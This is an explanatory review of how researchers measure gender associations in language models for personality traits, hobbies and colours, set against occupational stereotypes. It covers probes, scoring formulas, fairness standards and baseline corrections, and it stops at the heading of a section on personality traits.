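# Gender stereotypes about personality, hobbies and colours in language models, compared with stereotypes about jobs

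## What gendered associations are, and why research began with jobs

Language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of human writing. They pick up associations between ordinary words and gender from that writing. The best-known associations involve jobs. For example, a model tends to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she" and one about a carpenter with "he". Models also associate personality traits, hobbies and favourite colours with women or men, but researchers have studied those associations much less.

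A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one, weighted by the probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the model repeats the calculation.

The text "My friend is a nurse, and" doesn't give the friend's gender. But in the training text, sentences about nurses presumably continued with "she" more often than "he", and the model's probabilities reflect that pattern. For the next token, it might give "she" 40%, "he" 5%, and the other 55% to "I", "they", "the" and thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). Drawing at random from these probabilities would produce "she" eight times as often as "he", while always choosing the most likely token would produce "she" every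 time.

This can happen without any familiar stereotype in the sentence. In *Probing Explicit and Implicit Gender Bias through LLM Conditional Text Generation*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a small Llama model from Meta the words "My friend is talking on the phone", and it continued with "and she looks really happy". In *Disclosure and Mitigation of Gender Bias in LLMs*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that a Llama 2 model referred to a friend on an electric bicycle as "he".

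A gendered association is a model's tendency to link a word or description with one gender when the text gives none. An association is occupational if it concerns a job, and non-occupational if it concerns a personality trait, a leisure activity or a colour preference. A gender-neutral prompt is an input that names no gender, such as "My friend likes running". The model's choice of pronoun after this prompt may be partly unrelated to running, because a model can favour "he" or "she" for any friend. This general preference, present even without a stereotyped word, is the model's default gender skew.

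Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, define stereotypes as biases that are widely held among a group of people. A model's association may match a stereotype (nurse) or match nothing anyone would recognise (the electric bicycle). The harm people worry about when an association matches a stereotype is usually called representational harm, meaning damage done by the way a group appears in text or images, as opposed to the loss of a job or a loan. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which the company OpenAI presented its model GPT-3, describes two forms of this harm without using the term, entrenching existing stereotypes and producing demeaning portrayals.

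Gendered associations are different from unequal treatment of a person whose gender is known. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes stereotyping, which applies generalisations about groups, from discrimination, which means deciding differently about individuals because of protected characteristics that should not affect the outcome. Hiring tests look for discrimination. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) summarises one in which researchers had models pick the best candidate for 40 occupations from lists of names, which signalled gender. The models favoured white male names. Continuing the sentence "My friend is a nurse, and" involves no choice between applicants. A model could write "she" after every nurse and still rate John and Mary equally as applicants for a nursing post, so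 stereotyping and discrimination have to be measured separately.

### Why jobs came first

The most obvious reason research began with jobs is that governments count workers by sex, while no statistical office publishes comparable figures for personality traits or favourite colours. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), which introduced a set of test sentences called Winogender, chose occupations because matching US statistics existed. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used women's share of each occupation as its benchmark and called it an "objective metric" of social change. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) kept only the 62 British jobs that had reliable employment figures and a one-word name. It found a correlation of 0.57 between the gender lean of a job's name and the actual gender make-up of the job.

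Even the figures for jobs need some preparation. Chen and colleagues had to match two sources by hand because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts "Writers and Authors" in one category, while the study of public perceptions they used rates writers and authors separately.

Stereotypes about jobs also have clear legal consequences. Many countries forbid employers to choose between applicants by sex, so a company risks breaking the law if it sorts applications with a program that links engineering with men. Bolukbasi and colleagues described a milder, hypothetical case in which someone searches for computer science students and the software ranks John's web page above Mary's, although the pages differ only in the names. It is harder to see who is harmed when a program wrongly guesses who likes pink.

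Lists of occupation words were also readily available. Bolukbasi and colleagues used them because people interpret occupations easily and the words often capture common stereotypes, but noted that other sets of words would also work. Later researchers mostly stayed with jobs. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) replaced the occupations in one of its tests with those from WinoBias, a 2018 collection of test sentences, to make its tasks consistent. For personality, hobbies and colours, Dong and colleagues had to write their own lists in 2023. Sabir and Sharma's *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) still described existing benchmarks as crafted around occupational stereotypes, although by then *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) was testing professions alongside traits, actions, hobbies and colours.

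### The early landmarks, 2016 to 2020

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word embeddings, which are older and simpler than today's models. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers, and arithmetic on the lists can solve analogies. An embedding built from Google News articles completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The researchers had the embedding generate 150 pairs of words analogous to "she" and "he" and showed each pair to ten US crowd workers. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the pairs. Several of these involved hobbies or traits rather than jobs, such as sewing and carpentry, softball and baseball, and charming and affable. The researchers also asked crowd workers to suggest words that capture gender stereotypes,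 such as sewing and football. Of the 100 most frequent suggestions, the embedding placed 89% nearer to the expected pronoun, "she" or "he". But the researchers used only occupations when they had workers rate single words from the embedding as female, male or neutral.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (the Winogender paper has the same main title) to test programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", which is paired with a version that uses "she". The set has 3,160 sentences and covers 40 jobs. The stereotypical gender for each job is based on US labour figures, which range from 2% women for carpenters to 95% for secretaries. All three programs did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype, by an average of 21.1 points on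 F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 100. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls WinoBias foundational but notes that it is limited to two genders and a fixed set of 40 jobs.

In 2020, the research moved to models that write freely, when OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3. They gave it openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male words (man, male) and female words (woman, female) coming next. Of 388 occupations, 83% leaned male, meaning a male word was more likely to follow. Legislators, bankers and masons leaned strongly male, while nurses, midwives, receptionists and housekeepers leaned female. Putting "competent" before the job shifted the average further towards male words, while "incompetent" barely changed it. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that, for another model, Gopher, 34.2% of the occupations tested leaned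 female and the rest male. The measured bias fell substantially when the researchers counted only the words "male" and "female".

These figures are out of date, and the male lean in particular does not hold for models in general. Chen and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for story openings about people in 106 occupations. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. GPT-2 XL, an older model, gave 82% of its stories a male lead. The researchers suspect that the later training that makes models helpful and harmless caused the reversal. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't confirm it.

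The female lean also doesn't hold everywhere. Sabir and Sharma found that GPT-4o favoured "him" over "her" by 0.72 to 0.27 in sentences that end on a pronoun. The stories in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) contained more male cues than female ones, 0.61 to 0.39, and *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a difference of only about 2% across 25 occupations. The default gender skew evidently depends on the model and the task, so saying that models lean male or female means little without specifying both.

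### Equal shares, real shares and beliefs

Calling any of these numbers biased requires a standard to compare them with. Researchers use three, often without saying much about their choice.

The simplest standard is equal shares. Dong and colleagues (2024) say that a fair model should make female and male words equally probable when the input has no gender information. The second standard is the real-world share, so if 90% of nurses are women, "she" should appear about 90% of the time. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024) argue for this standard in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*. The third standard is what people believe, which researchers measure for jobs through surveys in which participants rate how male or female an occupation seems. These beliefs can differ from the real shares.

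The choice of standard can change whether a model seems to have improved. In an invented example, 80% of knitters are women, people believe that 90% are, and a model continues "My friend likes knitting, and" with "she" 95% of the time and "he" 5%. Its share of "she" is 45 percentage points above an equal split, 15 above the real share and 5 above what people believe. If the model is retrained to write "she" exactly half the time, it matches an equal split but moves further from the real share, from 15 points above it to 30 points below.

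The share of knitters who are women is easily confused with the share of women who knit. In a town of 1,000 women and 1,000 men where 80 of the women and 20 of the men knit, women make up 80% of the knitters, but only 8% of the women knit. Someone who hears that a friend knits can reasonably expect the friend to be a woman, but hearing that a friend is a woman gives almost no reason to expect that she knits. A survey that asks women whether they knit produces the 8% figure, which can't be used to predict a knitter's pronoun without data on men. If 60 men knitted instead of 20, women would be only 57% of the knitters, though 8% of women would still knit. The same distinction applies to a language model's probabilities. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024) uses separate tasks to test the probability of a descriptive word given a gender and the probability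 of a gender given the word.

Real models can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. Ko and colleagues ran WinoBias sentences through a range of models and scored each for balance, where 0 means equal treatment, and for alignment with US labour statistics, where 2 means a perfect match. Llama 2 7B scored 0.09 on both, so it was nearly balanced but its answers barely reflected the statistics. GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 for balance, the most skewed result on that test, and 2.10 for alignment, about the most accurate. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because no model can be balanced and also match the real shares of men and women in a job where those shares are unequal.

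Models' job choices seem to match public beliefs somewhat more closely than they match the facts. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, compared the job choices of four models with public perceptions and with labour figures, using a measure of rank agreement on which 1 means the same order. For "he", the agreement was 0.67 with perceptions and 0.50 with the figures; for "she", it was 0.49 and 0.46, hardly a difference. Chen and colleagues also found closer agreement with perceptions in all ten of their models, including those that filled most jobs with women. A model can write far too many women overall and still rank jobs, from most female to most male, roughly as people imagine them.

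### Should a model just follow the statistics?

One common view is that a model's pronouns should match labour statistics. Most nurses are women, so "she" is more likely to be right, and a model that writes "he" for half of all nurses misrepresents who works in hospitals. Ko and colleagues add that people disagree about what equal treatment is, whereas a labour statistic does not depend on anyone's idea of fairness. They also asked 58 people to choose the least objectionable of several answers. Participants chose "Not Sure" only about a quarter of the time, and their choices came fairly close to the real distribution (1.41, where 2 is a perfect match). But the survey was small, and its questions gave a person's gender and offered jobs as answers, so it tells us little about what people want when the job is given and the gender is not.

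But a gender-neutral prompt doesn't require a guess about gender. "My friend is a nurse, and" can go on with "they work nights" or "I worry about the hours", and Dong and colleagues consider "they" reasonable when the gender is unknown. Kotek and colleagues make the same point with sentences like "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person. The right answer to "who was late?" is that it's unclear from the sentence. The four models answered that way 5% of the time, although three of them mostly acknowledged the ambiguity when asked about it directly.

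The way models pick words creates another problem for the statistical view. Even if a model's probabilities exactly match the 80 to 20 split among knitters, it will write "she" every time if the decoding rule takes the most probable token, so its text will contain no male knitters. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already considered the objection that embeddings merely reflect a biased society, and granted that the associations might carry useful statistics in special cases. They still preferred to err on the side of neutrality because of the risk of amplification. Kotek and colleagues go further and object to using the statistics as a target, since today's shares partly reflect the barriers that once kept women out of certain professions.

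The reply is weaker where a text needs a gender. A story about a plumber with a full name will usually be about a man or a woman, so a thousand such stories will contain some proportion of each, whether or not anyone chose it. Ganguli and colleagues showed that developers can choose this proportion through instructions. With no special instruction, their models' pronouns correlated with US statistics on gender in each job at about 0.5. An instruction to avoid stereotypes brought the largest model's correlation close to 0, and one that supplied the percentages brought it close to 1. The researchers declined to say which was right, and suggested that different contexts may call for different notions of fairness. Official percentages exist for jobs but not for traits such as gracefulness, where an appeal to "the statistics" can easily become an appeal to what people already believe.

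## How the associations are measured

Most studies of traits, hobbies and colours give a model a sentence about someone of unstated gender, let it continue or answer, and look for gender in the result. Some examine the words the model writes, some the probabilities of those words, and others a name the model picks. The studies also use different formulas to turn the results into one number. The same model can seem heavily biased on one score and moderately biased on another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing its formula.

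### The "My friend" probe

Dong and colleagues published the most direct test in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It uses template prompts, fixed sentences with one slot to fill. A job or a personality trait goes after "My friend is", and a hobby or a colour goes after "My friend likes". Each of these four categories has its own list of about 40 words, and the team wrote every list by hand except the one for jobs.

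Each list seems to start with 20 words stereotyped as female and end with 20 stereotyped as male. The hobbies begin with sewing, cooking and painting and end with robotics, kayaking and metalworking. The traits go from compassionate and empathetic to innovative and reliable. Some placements are obvious, while others (taupe, ivory, loyal) are based on little more than the researchers' own sense of what people associate with men.

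The wording of the prompts can also distort the results. Going by the 2023 paper's description, one of its colour prompts would read "My friend likes salmon", which most people would take to be about fish. The 2024 template adds the word "color" after the slot, but Dong and colleagues suspect that words such as "aubergine" are still too rare for models to have learned much about them, which could make colours look less gendered than they are.

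The model receives a prompt and writes up to 50 more tokens. In 2023 the researchers tested six Llama models with the added instruction "Complete the sentence". In 2024 they tested ten models from four families and always took the most probable token. That makes the results repeatable, but we can't tell from a single continuation whether the model slightly preferred "she" or was nearly certain of it.

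The researchers then search the text for gender words. The 2023 list has ten female forms (she, her, hers, herself and she's, each with and without a capital letter) and the ten matching male forms. A continuation that calls the friend "Sarah" or "a lovely woman" contains no word on the list unless a pronoun follows. A "he" counts even if it refers to the friend's brother.

For comparison, the team also used sentences that were not chosen to reflect a stereotype. They adapted 364 test sentences from STS-B and 317 from SNLI, two collections of short sentences that researchers use to test language understanding. For example, they changed "A person is walking" to "My friend is walking". They used ChatGPT to generate another 400 sentences in two sets, one modelled on "My friend likes blue" and the other on "My friend is talking on the phone".

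These sentences are less neutral than they sound. In some, the friend is applying eye shadow, playing a harp or playing on a baseball team, and the ChatGPT sets include "My friend is a computer programmer". A model that writes "he" after that sentence is showing an ordinary occupational association. The comparison is therefore between words chosen for their stereotypes and words that were not chosen for that purpose.

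### Turning the answers into scores

The simplest of the team's measures is the Gender Attribute Score, or GAS. It is the share of continuations that contain at least one gender word:

GAS = continuations with a gender word ÷ all continuations

A score of 0 means the model never used a gender word, and the researchers treat lower scores as less biased.

The other two measures ignore the written text. They use the probabilities the model assigns to the very next token after the prompt. For the Gender Logits Difference, or GLD, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the female words (F) and all the male words (M), and calculate for each prompt:

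GLD = |F − M| ÷ (F + M)

They then average the results over all prompts. A GLD of 0 means the two genders are equally likely, and a GLD of 1 means all the probability assigned to gender words goes to one gender. If a model gives "she" 40% and "he" 5% after a sentence about a nurse, the GLD is 35 ÷ 45, or 0.78.

The third measure is a divergence, a standard way of expressing how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The 2023 paper calls it the Jensen–Shannon divergence score, and the 2024 paper calls its version the Attribute Distribution Distance. It works on matched pairs such as she and he, or herself and himself. For a pair whose female word has probability f and whose male word has probability m, the contribution is:

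½ × [ f × log(2f ÷ (f + m)) + m × log(2m ÷ (f + m)) ]

The researchers add up the pairs and average over the prompts. The 2024 version also adds a tiny constant to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If f and m are equal, both fractions are 1 and both logarithms are 0, so the divergence is 0.

With natural logarithms, the nurse example gives a divergence of about 0.077. If the model gives "she" 4% and "he" 0.5% after another sentence, the ratio between the genders is unchanged, so the GLD is still 0.78. But the divergence falls to about 0.0077, because both probabilities are a tenth as large. The divergence depends on how likely any gender word is to come next as well as on how the model divides probability between the genders, while GLD depends only on that division.

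This explains some odd-looking results that Dong and colleagues published for Llama's 70-billion-parameter chat model. The table shows six of their sentences.

| "My friend ..." | Female share | Male share | Divergence | Implied chance that a gender word comes next | How the model referred to the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is on a baseball team | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.167 | about 50% | "he" |
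| studies a calendar | 0.913 | 0.087 | 0.032 | about 16% | "she" |
| is playing a harp | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0.018 | about 6% | not at all |
| tries to feed a mouse to a snake | 0.040 | 0.960 | 0.001 | under 1% | "my friend" |
| is driving a car | 0.543 | 0.457 | 0.000 | unknown | "they" |
| is holding a leaf | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.000 | unknown | not at all |

The paper does not give the probability of a gender word, so the estimates in the table come from working backwards through the divergence formula, assuming natural logarithms, unadjusted probabilities and the same gender split in every pair of words.

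The harp and the baseball team are almost equally one-sided, with GLDs of 0.97 and 0.99, but the divergence for baseball is nine times as large. After the baseball sentence, the model was quite likely to continue writing about the player, and wrote that "he practices every day". After the harp sentence, it was much more likely to write about the music, and described beautiful melodies filling the room. If it had used a pronoun for the harpist, that pronoun would almost certainly have been "she".

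The divergence is closer to what readers will see, since a strong preference between two very unlikely words rarely affects the text. GLD is better for finding out whether a model links harps with women. The divergence is especially risky for comparing categories. If models use more pronouns after "My friend is a carpenter" than after "My friend likes teal color", jobs will get higher divergences even if the split between "he" and "she" is identical.

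In 2024, Dong and colleagues reported divergences of −2.460 for Llama 2 7B on the STS-B sentences and −1.962 for its chat version. Their formula can't produce a negative number, so they probably took the logarithm of the results. If they used base 10, −2.460 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.0035. With natural logarithms it would be 0.085, which seems too high, since the formula's maximum is about 0.35 and the model's GLD on the same sentences was only 0.288. Lower values still mean a fairer model, and on a base-10 scale the half-point gap between the two models would be a threefold difference in divergence.

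A more basic problem is that GAS treats any gender word as bias. Suppose a model continues 100 sentences about friends and writes "she" in 50 and "he" in the other 50, with no connection to what the friends do or like. Its GAS is 1, the worst possible score. A model that writes "she" in 30 continuations and avoids pronouns in the other 70 scores 0.3, although every gendered friend is a woman. So GAS measures how often a model mentions gender. Some people may want models to avoid mentioning gender when they have no information about it, but mentioning gender is different from associating knitting with women.

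On the template prompts, the comparison between two Llama 2 models depends on the measure. The chat version looks far more biased on GAS, at 0.900 against 0.650 for the basic 7B model, but their GLDs are almost equal, at 0.341 and 0.340. The chat version looks better on overall balance, because 48% of its continuations with gender words were female, compared with 61% of the basic model's. But an even balance doesn't rule out stereotyping. Half the items on the lists are stereotypically female and half are stereotypically male, so a model that wrote "she" for every nurse and knitter and "he" for every carpenter and weightlifter would also end up near 50%.

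GAS shows the same weakness on sentences that nobody chose for their stereotypes. The basic Llama 2 7B model scored 0.894 on the first ChatGPT set, 0.650 on the stereotyped templates and 0.353 on the SNLI sentences. ChatGPT's everyday statements are unlikely to be more stereotyped than a list containing "nurse" and "sewing". They probably scored higher because a statement about a friend's tastes leads naturally to another remark about the friend, while a description of a scene can continue with something else in the scene.

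### Explicit and implicit bias

Dong and colleagues call bias explicit when the text a model writes expresses gender, and implicit when the model gives male and female words different probabilities. GAS measures explicit bias, and GLD and the divergence measure implicit bias. A model can show either without the other. The snake sentence shows only implicit bias, since male words had 96% of the probability given to gendered words but the text never gave the friend a gender.

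Dong and colleagues also describe the reverse case, explicit bias without implicit bias. Llama 2 7B continued "My friend enjoys skydiving" with "and I enjoy watching him do it", although the female and male words had nearly equal probabilities, 0.12 and 0.13. But those probabilities are for the token straight after the prompt, and "him" came later. Nobody reported the probabilities at that point, and they may have been quite unequal. A finding of no implicit bias therefore covers only one position in the text, although a pronoun can appear anywhere in the 50 tokens.

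The researchers define implicit bias more strictly than they apply it. By their definition, any difference in probability between the paired words counts. In the published examples, however, they mark a sentence about a computer programmer as free of implicit bias with probabilities of 0.21 for female words and 0.30 for male ones. Allowing some difference is sensible because exact equality almost never happens, but they don't state how large a difference counts as bias.

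In psychology, "implicit bias" and "explicit bias" mean something else. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes implicit bias in people as automatic and unconscious, and explicit bias as something that social norms and personal values keep in check. Someone may sincerely reject a stereotype and still be influenced by it. Dong and colleagues' measure does not require a language model to have hidden attitudes of this kind. A decoding rule picks each written word from the model's probabilities, so implicit and explicit bias describe the same calculation before and after the rule picks a word.

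Anyone can count pronouns in a chatbot's answers, but GLD and the divergence require the probabilities of particular words, which companies often don't provide in full for their commercial models. This is one reason studies of newer models tend to rely on repeated sampling instead. If a researcher runs the same prompt 100 times with some randomness, the share of answers with "she" gives a rough estimate of the model's underlying tendency to use that word.

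### Asking the model for a name

Pronouns can't reveal gender associations in a language like Persian, which uses the same pronoun for women and men. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) asked models for first names instead. Their prompts covered 66 academic fields, ten professions, ten colours and ten sports, in both Persian and English. They ran each prompt 100 times on each of four models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen QwQ 32B), which gave 9,600 English names per model and slightly fewer Persian ones.

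Two commercial tools, Genderize.io and Namsor, then classified each name as female or male. Their results differed for 13% of the Persian names and 3.5% of the English ones. When the results differed, the researchers consulted Iran's official name register. They also checked 200 Persian names by hand and found that Genderize.io had classified 95% correctly and Namsor 86%. For English names, the figures were 98% and 97.5%. The tools have no category for names that women and men share.

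To summarise each category, Kalhor and Bahrak use a skew index. For each colour, say, they take the share of female names, p, and calculate |2p − 1|. The index is the average over all ten colours. An invented example with three colours shows how it works:

| Colour | Female names out of 100 | p | \|2p − 1\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Green | 50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Black | 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

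The average is 0.50. The formula is equivalent to GLD, because dividing the difference between the female and male totals by their sum always gives |2p − 1|. The only difference is that Kalhor and Bahrak apply it to counts of names rather than probabilities.

Like GLD, the index does not measure whether the names follow the stereotype. It would still be 0.50 if the model gave pink characters 5 female names and black ones 80, which would reverse the stereotype. It would also be 0.50 if every colour got 75 female names and 25 male ones, in which case the whole score would come from a general preference for female names.

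Chance can also raise the index, and mistakes in classifying names can lower it. A model that chose each name's gender by tossing a coin would score about 0.08 on average with 100 runs per prompt, because the result would rarely be exactly 50 to 50. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a colour with only female names appears to have 95% female names, and its score drops from 1 to 0.90. Since the tools make more mistakes with Persian names, this could hide some of the skew in Persian.

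That may contribute to a contradiction in the paper. Its abstract reports greater gender disparities in Persian than in English in every category, but the skew index is higher in English for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kalhor and Bahrak also attribute the low index for academic disciplines to male-skewed engineering and female-skewed education offsetting each other. The formula doesn't allow this, because it removes the direction of each discipline's skew before averaging. Fields could offset each other only within a discipline, and only if the researchers pooled their names first.

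Comparisons between categories are also difficult because the prompts differ in more than the word being tested. The prompts for professions describe a friend and ask for the friend's name, while those for colours and sports ask for a name for a character in a story the user is writing. A model may well choose names differently for friends and for fictional characters, so if colours appear more skewed than professions, the story framing could explain some of the gap.

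### Counting more than two genders

All these measures sort people into women and men. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) describes a broader test that includes "they" and neopronouns, which are newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze" that some non-binary people use. The index averages seven scores, which measure things such as whether a model uses the pronouns it is given and whether it solves maths problems equally well when the pronouns change. Two of the seven measure gendered associations.

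For these two, Shan and colleagues took over the "My friend" prompts. Traits, hobbies and colours together produce one score, called stereotypical association. Jobs produce another, called occupational fairness, from an expanded list of 40 male-dominated and 40 female-dominated occupations. The researchers prompt the model repeatedly for each word, with randomness turned up fairly high, and work out what share of the pronouns belongs to each group. The formula for one prompt is:

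Score = 1 − the sum, over all pronoun groups, of (share − 1/G)²

G is the number of groups, and the final score is the average over all prompts. Shan and colleagues leave "they" out of this calculation because most models use it so often that it would dominate the results. That leaves ten of the index's eleven groups, so the ideal share for each is 0.1.

A model that always writes "he" has a share of 1 for "he", which is 0.9 above the ideal of 0.1 and adds 0.9 squared, or 0.81, to the total. The other nine groups each have a share of 0, which is 0.1 below the ideal, so together they add 9 × 0.01, or 0.09. The total is 0.90, and the score is 1 − 0.90, or 0.10. For an even split between "he" and "she", the total is 2 × 0.16 plus 8 × 0.01, or 0.40, and the score is 0.60.

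| Pronouns for one prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Always "he", or always "she" | 0.10 |
| 80% "she", 20% "he" | 0.42 |
| 50% "she", 50% "he" | 0.60 |
| 10% for each of the ten groups | 1.00 |

Shan and colleagues describe the scores as running from 0 to 1, but the formula cannot produce a score below 0.10. The effective maximum was 0.60, because none of the models wrote a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. A score of 0.55 is therefore close to a perfect balance between women and men. With only ten continuations per prompt, it is also about what a model would average if it chose between "he" and "she" by coin toss.

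The score leaves out "they", so if a model writes "they" in nine continuations and "he" in one, "he" makes up all the pronouns that count, and the score is 0.10. The same model would do well on GAS, however, because "they" isn't on the list of gender words.

Like the skew index, the formula does not account for direction. A model that writes "he" for everyone scores 0.10, and so does one that writes "she" for knitters and "he" for weightlifters. Because traits, hobbies and colours share one score, a weak association with traits could mask a strong one with colours.

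The index covers 22 models, up to Llama 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which the researchers tested in May 2025. They also tried DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 but left them out of the main results because the models' output was persistently difficult to control. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a probe built around the next few words doesn't suit such models well.

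### Association tests

A separate line of research borrows from the Implicit Association Test, which was designed for people. Participants sort words as fast as they can, and psychologists compare their response times for different pairings. Someone who sorts more slowly when career words share a response key with women than when they share one with men is thought to associate careers more strongly with men.

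In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues adapted this idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) gives typical word lists, with career words such as "executive", "salary" and "office", family words such as "home", "parents" and "wedding", and names such as John, Paul, Amy and Joan.

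For each name, the researcher subtracts its average similarity to the family words from its average similarity to the career words. The researcher then averages these differences separately for the male and female names, subtracts the female average from the male one, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the differences across all the names to get the effect size. If the male average is 0.10, the female average is −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the effect size is 0.16 ÷ 0.10, or 1.6. An effect size of 0 means there is no difference between the male and female averages, and the maximum is 2.

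To check whether the result could be due to chance, the researcher reshuffles the names between the two groups many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original. With only a few words, a large effect size may still fail this check.

Other versions of WEAT go beyond jobs and test whether male and female words differ in their closeness to maths, science and the arts, which are interests as much as careers. But the test suits older embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, better than newer models, in which a word's numbers change with the sentence around it.

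Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, applied WEAT to GloVe, a set of fixed embeddings, and to BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. The career and family test gave an effect size of 1.81 on GloVe but 0.50 on BERT, where none of the five tests was statistically significant. When the researchers instead used BERT's own predictions for sentences such as "he likes" followed by a test word, all five tests found significant associations that WEAT had missed. WEAT can also exaggerate associations. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) recommends caution with its results and cites a 2019 proof that it systematically overestimates bias.

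Researchers test chatbots with a written version of the association test, in which the model matches words with groups. The result can depend heavily on whether the model reasons first. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching reasoning on reduced the measured bias by up to 91% in some settings, although the effect varied between models and kinds of bias. A study that doesn't report the reasoning setting is therefore hard to interpret.

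Lee and Lai's 2026 test counts the reasoning tokens a model produces while it works on career and family words, much as the original test timed people's responses. In an invented example, a model might produce 200 tokens when men are paired with career words and women with family words, and 260 when the pairs are swapped. The extra 60 tokens would suggest that the second pairing fits less well with what the model has learned, even if all its final answers were correct.

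The comparison with reaction time is only an analogy. People taking the original test have little time to think, whereas a reasoning model does its thinking in the tokens being counted. A model might also write more about an unusual pairing because it has noticed the stereotype and is considering how to respond, which would be a sign of caution. Separating these explanations would require reading the reasoning as well as counting tokens. The career and family words also don't directly measure stereotypes about hobbies or colours, which would need their own word lists.

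### Allowing for the default gender skew

Measuring the effect of a hobby on a model's choice of pronoun requires accounting for the model's default gender skew. If a model writes "he" three times as often as "she" for a friend who likes running, but does the same when the prompt gives no details about the friend, mentioning running has not changed the ratio.

Models' default gender skews can be large. In AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), Catarina Belém describes an audit of 28 models using sentences whose words had almost no statistical link to gender in the training data. All 28 models still showed clear gender preferences. Most were much more likely to produce "We appreciate that he's here" than the same sentence with "she", but favoured "she" with "plans adventurous vacations every year". On two of the five sets of sentences, the models systematically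 favoured the male version.

Newer models often favour women. In tests by Shan and colleagues, "she" made up 86% of Llama 4's pronouns after prompts about traits, hobbies and colours, and 72% of Claude 4 Sonnet's after prompts about jobs. Both sets of prompts are roughly balanced between female and male stereotypes, so a model that only followed the stereotypes would use "she" about half the time. The excess is most likely due to a general preference for "she".

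The scores from the "My friend" probe, the Persian study and the fairness index all compare the model with equal shares, and none of them corrects for this. Kurita and colleagues had already published a correction in 2019. To test the word "programmer", they had BERT fill the blank in "___ is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he". They then blanked out the job as well, leaving "___ is a ___", and recorded the probability of "he" again. The association is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. They did the same for "she" and took the difference between the two results.

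Invented figures for two hobbies show why this matters:

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | GLD | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hobby given | 24% | 8% | 0.50 | the baseline |
| Likes running | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | no association |
| Likes knitting | 15% | 15% | 0 | three times more female than the baseline |

By GLD, running is heavily gendered and knitting is neutral. The correction reverses this, because running raises the probability of both pronouns by a quarter and leaves their ratio at three to one, whereas knitting changes the ratio to one to one. Without the correction, a model with a strong male default can therefore look fair on the hobbies it links with women.

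Choosing the baseline is difficult. BERT can fill several blanks at once, but chatbots read from left to right and have no obvious equivalent of a blank. A researcher could use a bare "My friend", or "My friend likes this", or an average over many sentences, and the results may differ a lot. Dong and colleagues found that, among Llama 2 7B's continuations that contained gender words, 72% were female on the ChatGPT sentences modelled on the phone call, but 73% were male on the SNLI sentences. For OPT 6.7B, an older model from Meta, between 72% and 98% were male on every set.

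Kurita and colleagues' results suggest that their correction doesn't always remove all of BERT's default preference for "he". BERT associated 80% of 234 positive personality traits and 79% of 292 negative ones more strongly with "he" than with "she". It seems unlikely that most good traits and most bad ones are separately stereotyped as male. A simpler explanation is that BERT favours "he" more when a sentence contains a real adjective than when it contains a blank.

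Comparing words within one template avoids much of this. If the ratio of "she" to "he" is six to one after "My friend likes pink color" and two to one after "My friend likes black color", pink triples the ratio relative to black. A default that multiplies both ratios by the same amount cancels out. Because only the colour changes, the comparison isolates its effect, but it can't establish whether black on its own leans male.

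## Personality traits

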